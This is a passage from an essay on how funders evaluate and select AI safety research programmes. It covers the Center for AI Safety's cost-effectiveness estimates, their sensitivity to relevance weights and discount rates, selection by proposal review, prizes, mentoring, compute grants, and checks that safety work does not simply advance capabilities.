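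In one of the reports' simplified examples, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, and each moves 1% of their work from irrelevant problems to adversarial robustness for 60 years. Before any discount for delay, that produces 100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 QARYs, or 600 per million dollars.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at the NeurIPS conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
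| Prize for research on power-seeking (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Contest to detect trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One year of a very able scientist's work on trojans | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
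| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The table initially appears to strongly favor light outreach to many people. The social event cost about $15 per person, while the scientist costs $500,000. The model assumes that the scientist is 10 times as able as the average researcher and changes subject at least 100 times as much as people at the event, but the difference in cost outweighs both advantages.

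But the estimate for the social event is hard to believe. With roughly 300 people attending, 150 QARYs is about half a QARY each, and the model counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who went through the code was surprised that a social event could have such an effect. The effect comes from an assumption that attendance slightly changes people's research for many years. Because the event cost little, even a tiny assumed change makes it look cost-effective.

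Both reports disclose such problems. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* says that people supplied most of the assumptions after only brief thought, and that the modellers then adjusted them for consistency. The modellers estimated relevance by asking people who ran the programmes what participants worked on and how the programme might have changed it, and did not examine the participants' papers.

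The results depend heavily on the relevance weights. According to the report on professional programmes, two plausible views of relevance could produce estimates that differ more than a thousandfold. The hypothetical prize matches the trojan contest except that it offers $15,000 less in awards and has a more relevant topic, yet it scores about 19 times as high. Someone who agreed with Andrew Critch about robustness, or with critics of trojan research, would choose different weights and could reach a very different ranking.

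The discount for delay matters most when comparing students with professionals. At 20% a year, a year of research today is worth as much as six years of research eight years from now, when a current undergraduate might finish a doctorate. The modellers chose that rate because early researchers can shape a small field and draw others into it. But they acknowledge that some people think later research will be more useful because researchers will be able to study more advanced models. If research instead gains 20% in value each year, a year of it today is worth about a quarter as much as a year of it eight years from now.

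The model also leaves out most of the drawbacks of a larger field. It includes the cost of running a programme, but not the years of mentoring that recruits may need afterwards. It gives irrelevant work a value of zero, so a recruit who speeds up capabilities is counted as harmless. It also ignores effects that spread through the field, such as a change in what reviewers reward. These omissions all bias the estimates in favour of programmes that reach many people. The estimates provide much better support for the importance of choosing the right problem, since moving the same contestants to a more relevant topic costs almost nothing extra.

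### Raising relevance without testing beliefs

A funder can also raise r by judging projects instead of people. Suppose that 20 of the 200 open-call applicants propose relevant projects. Reviewers who accept 80% of the relevant proposals and 20% of the others will fund 52 people, 16 of whom do relevant work. This raises r from 0.1 to 0.31 and net relevant work from 10 to 13.4, slightly more than the believers' 13. This small advantage disappears if reading each proposal takes more than half a working day, so a short first stage of review is important.

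The UK's Alignment Project used this kind of selection, with a short first application that did not ask about beliefs. The Center for AI Safety did something similar with SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that measure the safety of AI systems. The competition, described in the center's *$250K in Prizes*, took entries on robustness and other topics until February 2025. It received nearly 100 entries and chose eight winners, according to the center's newsletter *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Judges considered, among other things, how clearly each entry assessed safety. The number of entries shows that researchers will compete on these terms, but not that the winning benchmarks measure anything that would matter in a catastrophe.

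Funders can also ask applicants to explain how a result would matter in more capable systems. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, for example, announced $50,000 in prizes for the best papers and another $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risk but did not have to accept them. The Center for AI Safety's model assumes that this scheme caused a small shift towards more relevant research, which the modellers thought plausible but had not measured.

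An explanation is most useful if it includes how the work could turn out to be irrelevant. In one of the sheets they filled in, on a method for detecting trojans, Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the work could fail to matter if today's trojans are very different from the hidden behaviour of advanced systems. A reviewer can test this by asking the researcher to try the method on behaviour that nobody planted. Without such a test, reviewers may reward good writing more than relevance, and any applicant can now get an AI model to write a persuasive explanation.

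Experienced advisers can also raise r, but they raise c too. If closer advice doubled r from 0.1 to 0.2 and c from 0.05 to 0.1, the open call's net work would double from 10 to 20. It would also take up 20 researcher-years of advisers' time, which a field short of senior people may not have. MATS has paired many newcomers with mentors, and Shlegeris says it has helped produce a huge amount of safety research that he is glad exists. He thinks it unclear whether MATS or his own organisation, Redwood Research, which takes a different approach, has done more to increase such research. MATS favours applicants who share its view of the risks, though, so we can't tell from its record how well mentoring works with sceptics. The Alignment Project also provides advisers, but it announced its first grants only in February 2026.

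Computing power is a cheaper form of support. By November 2023 the Center for AI Safety had given about 200 researchers free access to its cluster, and their 63 projects had produced 32 papers. In a survey, 70% of the laboratories that responded said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster. Some of the papers dealt with hard-to-detect trojans, and another found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". The Center did not report how relevant the papers were.

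The check on capabilities that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend is easier to apply. Suppose that, among ordinary image models, each extra percentage point of accuracy comes with one extra point on a test of spotting unfamiliar pictures. If a new method adds six points on the test and five points of accuracy, only one of the six goes beyond what the accuracy gain would predict, whereas all six would if accuracy hadn't changed. Hendrycks and Mazeika compared real models this way and found that more accurate ones tended to be better at spotting anomalies, but that researchers could improve anomaly detection without improving accuracy.

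Researchers should also report capability improvements unrelated to the score. One team built text adventure games to test whether AI agents behave morally. To finish its experiments in a reasonable time, it modified a popular software library so that the language model GPT-2 could generate text faster. The team admitted in its sheet that this contributed to capabilities, although similar tools already existed. A comparison of safety and accuracy scores would not have shown this contribution. Like Ren and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, these checks don't show whether the work is relevant.

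Reviewing funded work after several years would be the most informative measure. The report on the Center for AI Safety's professional programmes recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who did not take part. No such review seems to have been published for a programme open to sceptics. The Alignment Project is well placed to provide one. In 2029, reviewers who don't know which applicants received grants could compare recent papers by those it funded with papers by the 41 it shortlisted but turned down. The panel should include some reviewers who share Hendrycks's view of robustness and others who share Critch's, since reviewers who agreed on what counts as relevant could miss their own mistakes.
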